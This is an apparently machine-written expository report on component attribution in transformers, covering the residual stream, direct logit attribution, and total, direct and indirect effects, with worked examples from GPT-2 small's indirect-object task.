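# Measuring how much one component of a neural network directly contributes to its output

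## How a transformer adds up the outputs of its components

Component attribution estimates how much one part of a trained neural network contributes to a given output. It is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internal computations. Researchers who want to know how a language model picks the right name in a sentence, or completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", cannot study every part equally closely, so they often use attribution scores to decide where to look first. Later, they tend to use the same scores as evidence that a proposed explanation is correct, which requires the scores to be more reliable.

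Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer computes its prediction from a vector that is a sum, with each part of the network supplying a term. This makes a part's contribution easier to measure, because its term can be examined separately, but the value of that term can depend on the terms supplied by earlier parts.

### Tokens, logits and the residual stream

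A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It first computes a raw score for each token, the token's logit. A function called softmax then converts the scores $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_t = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the model's output probabilities, because the constant cancels in the softmax. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit of "Mary" exceeds the logit of "John" by 2, the model gives "Mary" $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times the probability of "John", regardless of the other tokens' logits. The logit of one answer token minus the logit of a rival is called the logit difference.

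A transformer has a vector for each token position. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 small, released by OpenAI in 2019), to which GPT-2 adds a second vector encoding the position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes something from the current vectors and adds the result to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added.

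A layer has two blocks. The first consists of attention heads, which move information between positions. For position $i$, a head computes a set of weights $a_{i,j}$ over that position and the earlier ones; the weights are positive and sum to 1. Its output, in the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, is

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j\, W_{OV}$$

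where $x_j$ is the stream at position $j$ and $W_{OV}$ is a matrix fixed in training. So a head that puts most of its weight on the word "Mary" adds to the current position a transformed copy of whatever the stream holds at "Mary". Textbook descriptions usually stack the results of all the heads in a layer and multiply the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues showed that this is the same as giving each head its own slice of the matrix and adding the outputs, which is why it makes sense to talk about one head's output at all.

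The second block is the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Each of its neurons computes a single number, its activation, and adds a fixed vector multiplied by that number to the MLP's output. That output is therefore a sum over neurons, so the model's output can be divided among individual neurons as well as layers and heads. A "component" can be a layer, a head, a neuron, or a direction within one of them.

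Put together, the final vector at the last position is

$$x_{\text{final}} = e + \sum_{l}\sum_{k} h^{l,k} + \sum_{l} m^{l}$$

with $e$ the embedding, $h^{l,k}$ the output of head $k$ in layer $l$, and $m^l$ the output of that layer's MLP. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads each, so the sum has 1 + 144 + 12 = 157 terms, leaving aside some constant bias vectors. Newer models alter some details. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, list two common changes: position information now usually enters inside the attention computation instead of through the embedding, and many MLPs have an extra gating matrix. Neither disturbs the sum.

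### From the final vector to the logits

The network then normalises the final vector. GPT-2 does this by subtracting the mean $\mu$ of the vector's entries, dividing by their standard deviation $\sigma$, then rescaling each entry by a learned factor and adding a learned constant. Finally, the network multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix, which has one column per vocabulary token. A token's logit is the dot product of the normalised vector with that token's column.

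For two rival names only the difference between their two columns matters. Call this direction $u$, with the mean subtraction and the learned rescaling folded into it. Then

$$\text{logit difference} = \frac{1}{\sigma(x_{\text{final}})} \sum_{c} c \cdot u + \text{constant}$$

where $c$ runs over the 157 terms. This is the invoice. Each component has a line, and the line is the dot product of its output with $u$, divided by $\sigma$.

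Because $\sigma$ depends on the whole vector, removing one term can also change how the others are scaled. In a made-up example, three terms have dot products 6, −2 and 1, $\sigma$ is 2.5, and there is no constant. The logit difference is 5 / 2.5 = 2, of which the first term contributes 6 / 2.5 = 2.4. If that term is deleted and $\sigma$ stays at 2.5, the logit difference becomes −0.4, a change of −2.4. If $\sigma$ instead drops to 2, the result is −0.5, a change of −2.5. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) fixed $\sigma$ at its value from the ordinary run, which makes each contribution exactly linear in its term. (The model they studied uses RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation that skips the mean subtraction, but the difficulty is the same.) This is a sensible choice, but it affects the measured contribution.

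A larger complication comes from the layers themselves, because each component computes its output from a stream that already contains the earlier outputs. Ferrando and colleagues work through a stripped-down case: two layers with one head each, where each head does nothing but multiply the stream by its matrix, $A$ in the first layer and $B$ in the second. The final vector is then

$$x + xA + xB + xAB$$

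Direct attribution assigns the last term to the second head, because that head added it to the residual stream. But deleting the first head would also remove the term, so in a sense it is a contribution of both heads. Researchers distinguish total, direct and indirect effects partly to keep track of terms like this one. In a real transformer the terms don't separate this neatly, because earlier outputs also change the later heads' attention weights and pass through the nonlinear functions in the MLPs.

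Some recent models depart from the plain sum altogether. *Hyper-connections* replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones and mix them at every layer. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, give the two update rules side by side. The standard one is $x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$. The newer one is

$$x_{l+1} = H_{\text{res}}\,x_l + H_{\text{post}}^{\top} F_l(H_{\text{pre}}\,x_l)$$

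where $x_l$ now holds $n$ streams and the $H$ matrices collect, redistribute and mix them. An output that enters at layer 5 passes through the mixing matrices of every later layer on its way to the end, so its line on the invoice depends on those matrices too. This is no longer an academic variant: *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a family of large models built this way. Peng and colleagues observe that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not carry over directly. In their own experiments on a 781-million-parameter model, they stored the mixing matrices from an undisturbed run and froze them before zeroing any stream.

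### A running example: indirect object identification

Much of the evidence about attribution methods comes from one small task in one small model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The natural next word is "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject, which appears twice. To solve the task, it is enough to collect the names so far, discard any that occurs more than once, and output the one that is left.

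Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects that are each a single token, so that corresponding words line up by position. Over 100,000 examples, the logit of the indirect object exceeded that of the subject by 3.56 on average, which corresponds to odds of roughly 35 to 1. The indirect object had the higher logit in 99.3% of examples. Its average probability was only 49%, because many other words can follow "gave a drink to".

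The 99.3% figure compares only the two names. *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), scores the text the model generates, so the right name has to beat every other token. GPT-2 small reached 92% on its version of the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7% on another set of prompts. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence that mentions the indirect object a second time ("Mary had a good day"), the average logit difference fell to 1.23 and the model preferred the wrong name in 23% of cases. Inserting a sentence that repeated the subject instead did not hurt performance, which fits the idea that the model relies on detecting repeated names.

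In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give a practical reason to score the task by logit difference rather than probability. A component that adds 2 to a token's logit may raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started, but the logit difference changes by 2 either way. The logit difference is also unaffected by components that raise both names' logits equally, such as those that only encode that a name should come next. However, they warn that it can rise because the wrong name's logit fell, even if the right name's logit didn't rise, so it helps to look at the two logits separately as well.

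Most of the methods also need a second prompt to compare with, matched to the first. For the Mary and John sentence there are several candidates:

| Prompt | Correct name | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | (clean prompt) |
| When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to | John | which name repeats |
| When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | Mary | order of the first two names |
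| When Mary and John went to the store, Bob gave a drink to | none | no name repeats |

From here on, the standard counterfactual prompt is the one in the second row, where changing one word changes the correct answer. Because the two names trade roles, the Mary-minus-John logit difference on such prompts should average about −3.56, some 7.1 below its value on the clean ones. That drop gives a scale for judging effects. Wang and colleagues mostly used something closer to the last row, with three unrelated names in place of the original two. The choice of counterfactual matters because comparing two prompts can't reveal the effect of anything they share, such as the fact that a name comes next. Mueller and colleagues even hold that the counterfactual input largely defines the task.

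### Interventions and their sign

The sum describes a single run of the network. To find out what difference a component makes, researchers intervene in a run. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the basic method. Researchers first run the network on one prompt and save its activations, the intermediate values it computes. They then run it on the other prompt, replace one chosen activation with its saved value, and let the run continue. Finally, they compare the output with that of an unmodified run.

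For example, to replace the output of head 9.9 in GPT-2 small (layer 9, head 9, both counted from zero), an experimenter first runs the counterfactual prompt and stores the head's output at the last position. The experimenter then runs the clean prompt. Layers 0 to 8 run as usual, the stored vector replaces the head's own output in layer 9, and the layer 9 MLP and all of layers 10 and 11 compute their outputs from the altered stream. If this lowers the logit difference from 3.6 to 1.6, the effect of the intervention is −2. Common alternatives to the stored vector are a vector of zeros and the head's average output over many prompts.

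The convention here is always the output after the intervention minus the output before it. McGrath and colleagues use the same one, with the notation $\text{do}(H = \tilde h)$ for setting component $H$ to the value $\tilde h$:

$$\text{effect} = \text{LD}\big(x \mid \text{do}(H = \tilde h)\big) - \text{LD}(x)$$

with LD for the logit difference on prompt $x$. Removing a helpful component therefore has a negative effect. Wang and colleagues found that replacing the outputs of heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 lowers the logit difference sharply; these heads place most of their attention on the indirect object and copy it to the output. Replacing 10.7 or 11.10 raises it, so those two normally push against the right answer. Signs cause a fair amount of confusion in this literature, because a head whose line on the invoice reads +2 would, in the simplest case, have an effect of −2 when removed, and some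 papers report the size of the drop as a positive number.

McGrath and colleagues scored every layer of a 7-billion-parameter language model in two ways, first by reading the layer's output through the unembedding matrix, and then by replacing that output and rerunning the rest of the model. The two scores were poorly correlated except in the late layers, and the first score was larger for most prompts and layers. The researchers had expected the second to be larger, because replacing a layer's output should also disrupt the later layers that use it.

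Suppose a paper reports that head 9.9 contributes 2 logits. The researchers may have projected the head's output onto the Mary-minus-John direction in one ordinary run. Or they may have replaced the output with zeros, or with its value from the sentence in which Mary does the giving, and either let the later layers respond or held them at their original values. These methods can give different numbers for the same head on the same sentence, so readers need to know what the researchers changed, what they held fixed, and what they compared the result with.

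## Total, direct and indirect effects

Letting the later layers respond to a replacement measures its total effect, while holding them at their original values measures its direct effect. These terms were used in causal inference well before anyone applied it to language models. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, first published in 2001, gives the example of a birth-control pill that may cause blood clots. Pregnancy also promotes clots, so the pill may raise the risk directly while lowering it by preventing pregnancy. Its total effect is the change in the rate of clots when women take it. Its direct effect is the change there would be if they took it and their chance of pregnancy stayed the same. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces this definition to Robins and Greenland, who in 1992 called it the "pure" direct effect. Pearl renamed it the "natural"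 direct effect, and both names are still used.

Total, direct and indirect effects are defined using a causal model, which is a set of variables, each with an equation that computes its value from other variables. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a constant. A trained network already has the form of a causal model, with activations as the variables, layers as the equations and the prompt supplying the outside conditions. McGrath and colleagues therefore treat the network's computation graph as its causal graph.

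McGrath and colleagues describe the situation with neural networks as almost the opposite of most causal analysis, and another of Pearl's examples shows why. A drug gives some patients headaches, they take aspirin, and the aspirin changes how well the drug works. To find the drug's natural direct effect, a researcher has to compare each untreated patient with the same patient given the drug, but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. Robins and Greenland pointed out that this would mean testing the same people with and without treatment, which is rarely possible. Much of the theory of mediation is about the assumptions that let researchers estimate such quantities anyway. With a network, researchers can compute the counterfactual with another run on the same prompt and the same weights, but the network's variables have no obvious meaning. It is clear why someone would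 ask about aspirin, but much less clear why they should ask about one particular neuron, and McGrath and colleagues consider the right unit of analysis an open question.

### The three definitions

Let $Z$ be the component under study, $z$ its value on prompt $u$, and $z'$ the replacement. $M$ stands for all the other components and $m$ for their values in the ordinary run. Their values become $m'$ when an experimenter sets $Z$ to $z'$ and the network recomputes everything after it. With $Y$ for the output, the three effects are

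$$\text{total} = Y(u \mid \text{do}(Z = z')) - Y(u)$$

$$\text{direct} = Y(u \mid \text{do}(Z = z',\, M = m)) - Y(u)$$

$$\text{indirect} = Y(u \mid \text{do}(Z = z,\, M = m')) - Y(u)$$

On the Mary and John sentence, the experimenter measures the total effect of head 9.9 of GPT-2 small by replacing the head's output and letting the later layers recompute their outputs, as in the earlier example. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter makes the same replacement but overwrites the output of every later component with its saved value from the ordinary run. Measuring the indirect effect takes two runs. In the first, the experimenter replaces the head's output and saves what the later components output. In the second, the experimenter keeps the head's original output and inserts those saved values into the later components.

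McGrath and colleagues' formula for the indirect effect differs slightly because it takes $m'$ from a run on the other prompt. The two versions agree only if the difference between the prompts reaches the later components through $Z$ alone. Otherwise, their version also includes differences that reach those components through other paths.

More confusingly, many papers would call the total effect of head 9.9 an indirect effect. In those papers the cause is the change of prompt, and the head is a mediator, meaning that the change reaches the output partly through it. Replacing the head's output with its value from the counterfactual prompt therefore measures the indirect effect of the *prompt* through the *head*. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, use the term this way, as does Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*.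 *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech* (2026) uses it for the "relative contribution" of a hidden state, measured by restoring the state's clean value in a run on a corrupted prompt. The experiments are the same under either name. From here on, this report treats the component as the cause, as McGrath and colleagues do.

### A worked example

Suppose that a component $A$ feeds both the output and a later component $M$, with

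$$M = A, \qquad Y = 2A + M + A \cdot M$$

In the ordinary run $A$ is 1, and the experimenter replaces it with 0. Four combinations of values give all three effects:

| $A$ | $M$ | $Y$ | Change from the ordinary run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | (ordinary run) |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | total effect: −4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | direct effect: −3 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | indirect effect: −2 |

The direct and indirect effects sum to −5, which overshoots the total by 1. The culprit is the product $A \cdot M$, which is worth 1 in the ordinary run and vanishes if either factor does. Both the direct and the indirect effect include its loss, but it can only disappear once. The missing +1 is the interaction:

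$$Y(0,0) - Y(0,1) - Y(1,0) + Y(1,1) = 0 - 1 - 2 + 4 = 1$$

This is the "mediated interaction" in a scheme by the statistician Tyler VanderWeele, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes in full.

The effects also depend on the starting point. Restoring $A$ from 0 to 1 has a total effect of +4, a direct effect of +2 and an indirect effect of +1, whereas removing $A$ has a direct effect of −3. Pearl proved that the total effect of a change always equals its direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. For removing $A$, this gives −3 − 1 = −4. In a linear model, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effects, so the total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

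Another way to make the direct and indirect effects add up to the total is to change one thing at a time. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) does this for any set of routes from cause to outcome, letting the change travel first along the chosen routes and then along all the others as well. In the example, changing $A$ and then $M$ gives −3 and −1, whereas changing $M$ and then $A$ gives −2 and −2, because the effect of the product is counted in whichever change comes first. Shapley values, from game theory, average over the orders. The term "natural indirect effect" also has two meanings. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) explains that Pearl's version keeps the cause at its starting value, which gives −2 in the example. VanderWeele calls that the "pure" indirect effect and uses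 "natural" for the version with the cause already changed, which gives −1.

Interaction can account for the entire total effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates certain proteins and then attacks a disease together with them. For an untreated patient, neither the drug nor the activated proteins would do anything alone, so the direct and indirect effects are both zero, even though the total effect is a cure. For a patient already on the drug, removing either the drug or the activated proteins undoes the cure, so the direct and indirect effects are each as large as the total effect.

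The direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect, even under "cross-world independence". This is roughly the assumption that the mediator's value under one condition is statistically independent of the outcome under another. *CausalPrune* (2026), which proposes a method for discarding image tokens in vision-language models, mistakenly states that the effects do add up under this assumption. Pearl used such an assumption for a different purpose, to show when researchers can estimate the effects from data. The equations for $A$ and $M$ contain no randomness, so the assumption holds trivially, yet the sum still differs from the total by 1.

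### When the effects add up in a transformer

In a transformer, however, the sum can be exact. Let $c$ be the component's output at the last position and $m_k$ the outputs of the later components there, with $u$ again the direction that separates the two names. If the experimenter freezes the normalisation factor $\sigma$, the logit difference is linear in these outputs. Replacing $c$ with $c'$ changes each $m_k$ to some $m_k'$ and leaves the other terms of the final vector alone, so

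$$\text{total} = \underbrace{\frac{(c' - c)\cdot u}{\sigma}}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{(m_k' - m_k)\cdot u}{\sigma}}_{\text{indirect}}$$

This holds no matter how nonlinear the later components are. A head in layer 11 may multiply two earlier outputs, but its own output is still added to the final vector as one term, and the whole change in that term is part of the indirect effect. The indirect effect is therefore the sum of the changes in the later components' own outputs along $u$.

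The earlier three-term example had dot products of 6, −2 and 1 and a $\sigma$ of 2.5. Suppose the 6 comes from the component under study, and the −2 comes from a later layer that writes it only in response to that component. If the component's output is replaced with zeros and $\sigma$ stays at 2.5, the direct effect is −2.4 and the indirect effect is +2 / 2.5 = +0.8. The total effect is −1.6, which takes the logit difference from 2 to 0.4. If the network instead recomputes $\sigma$ and gets 2, the new logit difference is 0.5 and the total effect is −1.5, which no longer equals the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

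In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that replacing a single component of Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model, usually changed the normalisation factor little. This is because the last few layers contribute most of the final vector's size. They warn that the approximation may fail for components in those layers, especially when the replacement is a vector of zeros.

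The result also requires $M$ to include every later component. Vaidvanathan and colleagues study the other common case, in which the prompt is the cause and a single head is the mediator. Changing the prompt affects the later layers both through the head and around it, and those layers combine the two influences nonlinearly. They prove that the interaction is zero if the rest of the network only adds the two influences, but this is not guaranteed in an ordinary transformer.

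### Components with no total effect, or no direct effect

Even when the numbers add up, they can be hard to interpret. McGrath and colleagues give two toy circuits in which a component $x$ takes its value from the input $u$ and the output is $y = x + f$, where $f$ is a later component. In the erasure circuit $f = -x$, so the later component cancels whatever $x$ writes. In the self-repair circuit $f$ is 0 as long as $x = u$, but becomes $u$ if $x$ takes any other value. With an input of 3, and $x$ replaced by 0, the results are:

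| | Erasure | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ in the ordinary run | 3 | 3 |
| $f$ in the ordinary run | −3 | 0 |
| $y$ in the ordinary run | 0 | 3 |
| Total effect | 0 | 0 |
| Direct effect | −3 | −3 |
| Indirect effect | +3 | +3 |

All three effects are the same in both circuits, even though $x$ supplies the entire output in one and its signal never reaches the output in the other. A researcher has to look at what $f$ does in the ordinary run to tell the circuits apart. McGrath and colleagues found both patterns in a real language model, though the compensation was usually partial.

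Mueller discusses a similar case from the philosophy of causation. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. Survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but survival doesn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived if the boulder had never moved. The boulder's direct effect is fatal, and its indirect effect, through the ducking, cancels it. Mueller warns readers of diagrams showing which components influence which not to infer that $A$ affects the output just because $A$ affects $B$ and $B$ affects the output. The inference is safer when $B$ is a bottleneck that all of $A$'s influence must pass through, such as the entire residual vector, but single heads and neurons are rarely bottlenecks.

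The reverse case, a total effect with no direct effect, is common. In the running example, the prediction comes from the last position, the word "to". A head's output at the second "John" can reach "to" only if a later attention head moves it there. A unit at an earlier position therefore has a direct effect of exactly zero, as McGrath and colleagues point out. The heads that detect the repeated name at the second "John" are in this group, so their total effect is entirely indirect.

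### What "direct" is relative to

Pearl defines a direct effect as one that no other variable *in the model* mediates, so it depends on which variables the model has. In the worked example the product $A \cdot M$ was part of the output equation. Suppose instead that a separate component $N$ computes it:

$$M = A, \qquad N = A \cdot M, \qquad Y = 2A + M + N$$

The computation is unchanged, and replacing $A$ with 0 still has a total effect of −4. But measuring the direct effect now means holding both $M$ and $N$ at 1, which gives $Y = 2$ and a direct effect of −2 rather than −3. The indirect effect is still −2, and the interaction is gone. Likewise, the sum above has no interactions in a transformer because any product of earlier outputs is computed by some later component, as long as the researcher counts that component as a separate node.

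Researchers have some freedom in choosing what counts as a node, and their choice can change the direct effect. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that merging or splitting nodes gives a coarser or finer graph of the same computation. Lieberum and colleagues treated each attention head and each MLP at every token position as a node, and suggested that single neurons or groups of neurons might be better units for future work. Suppose that an attention block adds 2 to the logit difference and the MLP in the same layer responds by subtracting 0.5. If the two are separate nodes, removing the attention block has a direct effect of −2 and an indirect effect of +0.5. If the whole layer is one node, removing it has a direct effect of −1.5. Mueller advises stating explicitly what the nodes are, which is easy to do and settles many apparent disagreements.

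The direct effect also depends on the replacement value, because $c$ appears in the formula only in the difference $c' - c$. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit difference on the clean prompt and −2 on the counterfactual one. Its direct effect is −2 if the experimenter replaces its output with zeros and −4 if the replacement comes from the counterfactual prompt. McGrath and colleagues say that the replacement's own effect on the output is typically negligible when researchers choose its source well. But they took replacements from unrelated factual prompts, whereas a counterfactual prompt with the names swapped is meant to push the logit difference the other way.

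The direct effect also depends on the values at which the other components are held. Pearl's natural direct effect holds them at their values from the ordinary run, while his *controlled* direct effect holds them at any values the researcher picks. In the first version of the worked example, holding $M$ at $m$ makes the controlled direct effect of removing $A$ equal to $-(2 + m)$, which is −3 at $m = 1$ but −2 at $m = 0$. Pearl gives the example of a patient who takes aspirin only if treated, and whose treatment works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect of treating this patient is zero, because without treatment there was no aspirin, but the controlled direct effect with aspirin fixed at a normal dose is not zero. An experimenter who zeroes the later layers instead of freezing them is measuring a controlled direct effect, and should expect a different result.

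### Which effect is the contribution

Either the direct effect or the total effect could reasonably be called a component's "contribution". The direct effect measures how far the component's own output moved the logits in the actual run, with everything else left as it was. Together, the direct effects of all components account for every change in the logits, since each change eventually arrives through some component's direct effect, as McGrath and colleagues observe. The total effect measures how much the output depends on the component, which is what someone who plans to delete it needs to know. It also stays the same when a researcher redraws the computational graph.

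A component's direct effect can differ greatly from its total effect. Lieberum and colleagues gave Chinchilla multiple-choice questions and measured how much each head and MLP directly raised the logit of the correct letter. They found that 45 of them accounted for 80% of the summed positive direct effect. To measure total effects, they replaced the output of each of the 45 with its output on a question with a different answer and let later layers respond to the change. The total effects tracked the direct effects "only somewhat". The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects. The researchers suspected that later layers weaken scores that are too strong, but they did not check this and had no satisfying explanation. Head 18 in layer 24 had a total effect far larger than its direct effect. It moves information from the text of the correct answer to the last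 position, where later heads use it to find the letter. Ranking components by direct effect is a reasonable way to locate where an answer enters the output, but it badly underrates heads like this one.

The total effect is also problematic in the self-repair circuit, where $x$ supplies the whole output but has a total effect of zero. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is then the one that has the effect in the intact network or the one that compensates after the ablation. They suggest that theories of *actual causation*, especially Joseph Halpern's, may help. These theories are meant to identify which events caused a particular outcome on a particular occasion.

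Philosophers have long known that asking whether an effect would have happened anyway isn't enough to identify its causes. In an example Mueller takes from the literature, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit it at once, neither throw made a difference, because the other would have broken the bottle anyway. This is overdetermination. If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives, her throw preempts his. Mueller classes self-repair in language models as preemption. He notes that no one had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model, where several causes of one effect usually add up.

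Halpern's modified definition of causation, which *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) adopts, handles preemption by holding some variables at their actual values. An event counts as a cause if changing it changes the outcome while some such set of variables is held fixed. In the paper's example, a woman with bad credit is refused a loan because of her gender, so she never fails a credit check. If she had been a man, she would have failed the check and still been refused. But if the check is held at its actual value, "not failed", changing her gender gets her the loan and changing her credit score does not, so her gender counts as the cause.

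In the self-repair circuit, this means holding $f$ at 0 and replacing $x$, which is the same experiment that measures the direct effect. The output falls from 3 to 0, so $x$ counts as a cause, as it should. In the erasure circuit, the test holds $f$ at −3, and replacing $x$ changes the output from 0 to −3. So $x$ also counts as a cause of the output being zero, which is odd because the output of that circuit is zero whatever $x$ is, unless $f$ is held fixed. The test also gives a yes or no rather than an amount, and most components would pass it in a network where nearly every component has some small effect.

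Researchers also disagree about the theory itself. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues that the two main theories in the tradition of Halpern and Pearl violate a principle that any such theory should respect. Mueller thinks that interpretability researchers can keep to ordinary counterfactuals, which are easy to test in a network, provided they also try replacing components in combination and inserting signals where they are normally absent. In his view, the right measure depends on its purpose. Someone pruning a model may need only the components that change its output, while someone predicting how it will behave on new inputs also needs the ones that build its intermediate results.

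## Reading the direct effect from a component's output

In a transformer, one ordinary run is enough to measure the direct effects of all components, whereas measuring them by intervention takes a separate run for each. Once the normalisation factor is frozen, a component's direct effect depends only on its own output and the fixed weights that turn the final vector into logits. Calculating the effect from these is called direct logit attribution. For a model with 8 billion parameters, Nadaf (2026) reports in *reward-lens* that attributing the output to all 64 attention and MLP blocks takes about 10 seconds, while replacing each block in turn and rerunning the model takes about 30 minutes.

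### From the logit to a component's share

The derivation starts with the normalisation that GPT-2 applies to the final vector $x$:

$$N(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta$$

Here $\gamma$ is the gain, which holds one learned factor per entry, $\beta$ is a learned constant vector, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. With $w_t$ for the unembedding column of token $t$, the token's logit is

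$$z_t = \frac{(x - \mu)\cdot(\gamma \odot w_t)}{\sigma} + \beta \cdot w_t$$

Almost everything in this formula is linear in $x$. The mean subtraction is linear because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so we can subtract each component's own mean from its output. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that researchers can fold the mean subtraction, the gain and the constant into the neighbouring weights. The remaining step is the division by $\sigma$, which depends on all the components at once.

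The usual convention is to freeze $\sigma$ at its value from the ordinary run. The final vector is the sum of the component outputs $c$, so the logit is then a sum too, and each component's share of it is

$$\text{share}_t(c) = \frac{(c - \bar c)\cdot(\gamma \odot w_t)}{\sigma}$$

with $\bar c$ for the mean of $c$'s entries. The shares of all the components, plus the constant $\beta \cdot w_t$, add up to the logit exactly. In a model with RMSNorm, $\bar c$ and $\beta$ drop out and $\sigma$ is the root mean square of the final vector's entries.

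The share is also the direct effect of zero ablation, apart from its sign. If we replace $c$ with zeros and freeze $\sigma$ and every other component, the term for $c$ disappears from the sum and the logit falls by exactly the share. Attribution therefore always implicitly compares a component's output with zero.

Freezing $\sigma$ is a convention, because the network would recompute it if the component were removed. When Baroni and colleagues accounted for this in GPT-2 small, they found that the readings taken with $\sigma$ frozen were off by about 49% of the average direct effect for attention heads.

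### An example in two dimensions

Take a model whose vectors have two entries, with RMSNorm and a gain of 1. A head writes (3, 0), everything else together writes (1, 2), and the answer's direction is (1, 0). The final vector is (4, 2), so

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{4^2 + 2^2}{2}} = \sqrt{10} \approx 3.162$$

and the answer's logit is 4 / 3.162 = 1.265. The head's share is 3 / 3.162 = 0.949, and the remaining 0.316 comes from everything else. Replacing the head's output with zeros while $\sigma$ stays at 3.162 gives a logit of 1 / 3.162 = 0.316, a fall of 0.949, as it should. (If the network recomputes $\sigma$, the fall is only 0.632.)

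A rival token with the direction (0, 1) would have a logit of 2 / 3.162 = 0.632, to which the head contributes nothing. The logit difference between the answer and the rival is also 0.632, and its direction is (1, −1). The head's share of this difference is still 0.949, but the share of everything else is now (1 − 2) / 3.162 = −0.316. The rest of the network raises the answer's logit but makes the answer less likely relative to the rival, because it raises the rival's logit twice as much.

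### Which tokens to compare

A share of a single logit can therefore be misleading. Softmax ignores any amount that a component adds to all the logits, but the raw share includes it. The remedy is to centre the logits, which means subtracting their average over some set of tokens $S$. In the formula for the share, this replaces $w_t$ with

$$w_t - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} w_s$$

If $S$ contains only the answer and one rival, the centred share is half the component's share of the logit difference.

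The measured effect depends on the choice of $S$. In their multiple-choice study of Chinchilla, Lieberum and colleagues considered centring over the whole vocabulary and over the four letters A, B, C and D. If a component adds 2 to the logit of every letter and nothing to other tokens, its centred effect on the correct letter is close to 2 when the average runs over the whole vocabulary, and zero when it runs over the letters. Such a component helps the model answer with a letter but doesn't help it choose the correct one. The researchers wanted to know how the model chooses the correct letter, so they centred over the letters, while noting that a full investigation would need both versions.

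Measuring a component's direct effect on the difference between two words' scores doesn't require either word to be correct. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) gave a small language model long strings of the symbols B and C and tracked its preference between the words "various" and "successful". Neither word is a correct answer, and the order of subtraction only determines which preference counts as positive.

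A reward model scores how much people would like an answer, and developers use these scores to train chatbots. Its final weights are a single vector instead of one column per token, so there is only one output number to attribute. Nadaf's library for reward models uses that vector wherever the usual methods use the unembedding matrix.

### Dividing a head by token and an MLP by neuron

A head's output is itself a sum over the positions it attends to, so its share divides further. With $u$ for the direction in question (gain and centring included), the part that comes from position $j$ is

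$$\frac{a_j\,(x_j W_{OV})\cdot u}{\sigma}$$

where $a_j$ is the attention weight on that position, $x_j$ is the vector the head reads there, and $W_{OV}$ is the head's own matrix. For a head that copies names, most of the share should come from the word "Mary". The formula takes the attention weights as given. It doesn't credit whatever made the head look at "Mary" in the first place, which may be the work of several earlier heads.

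In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the same division, without the normalisation, on prompts in which the user's instruction contradicts the system's. For each head, they add up the contributions from each instruction separately. They then select the heads where the user's instruction has the larger total and rescale what those heads read from each instruction. In one test with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this raised compliance with the system's instruction from 6.8% to 83.5%.

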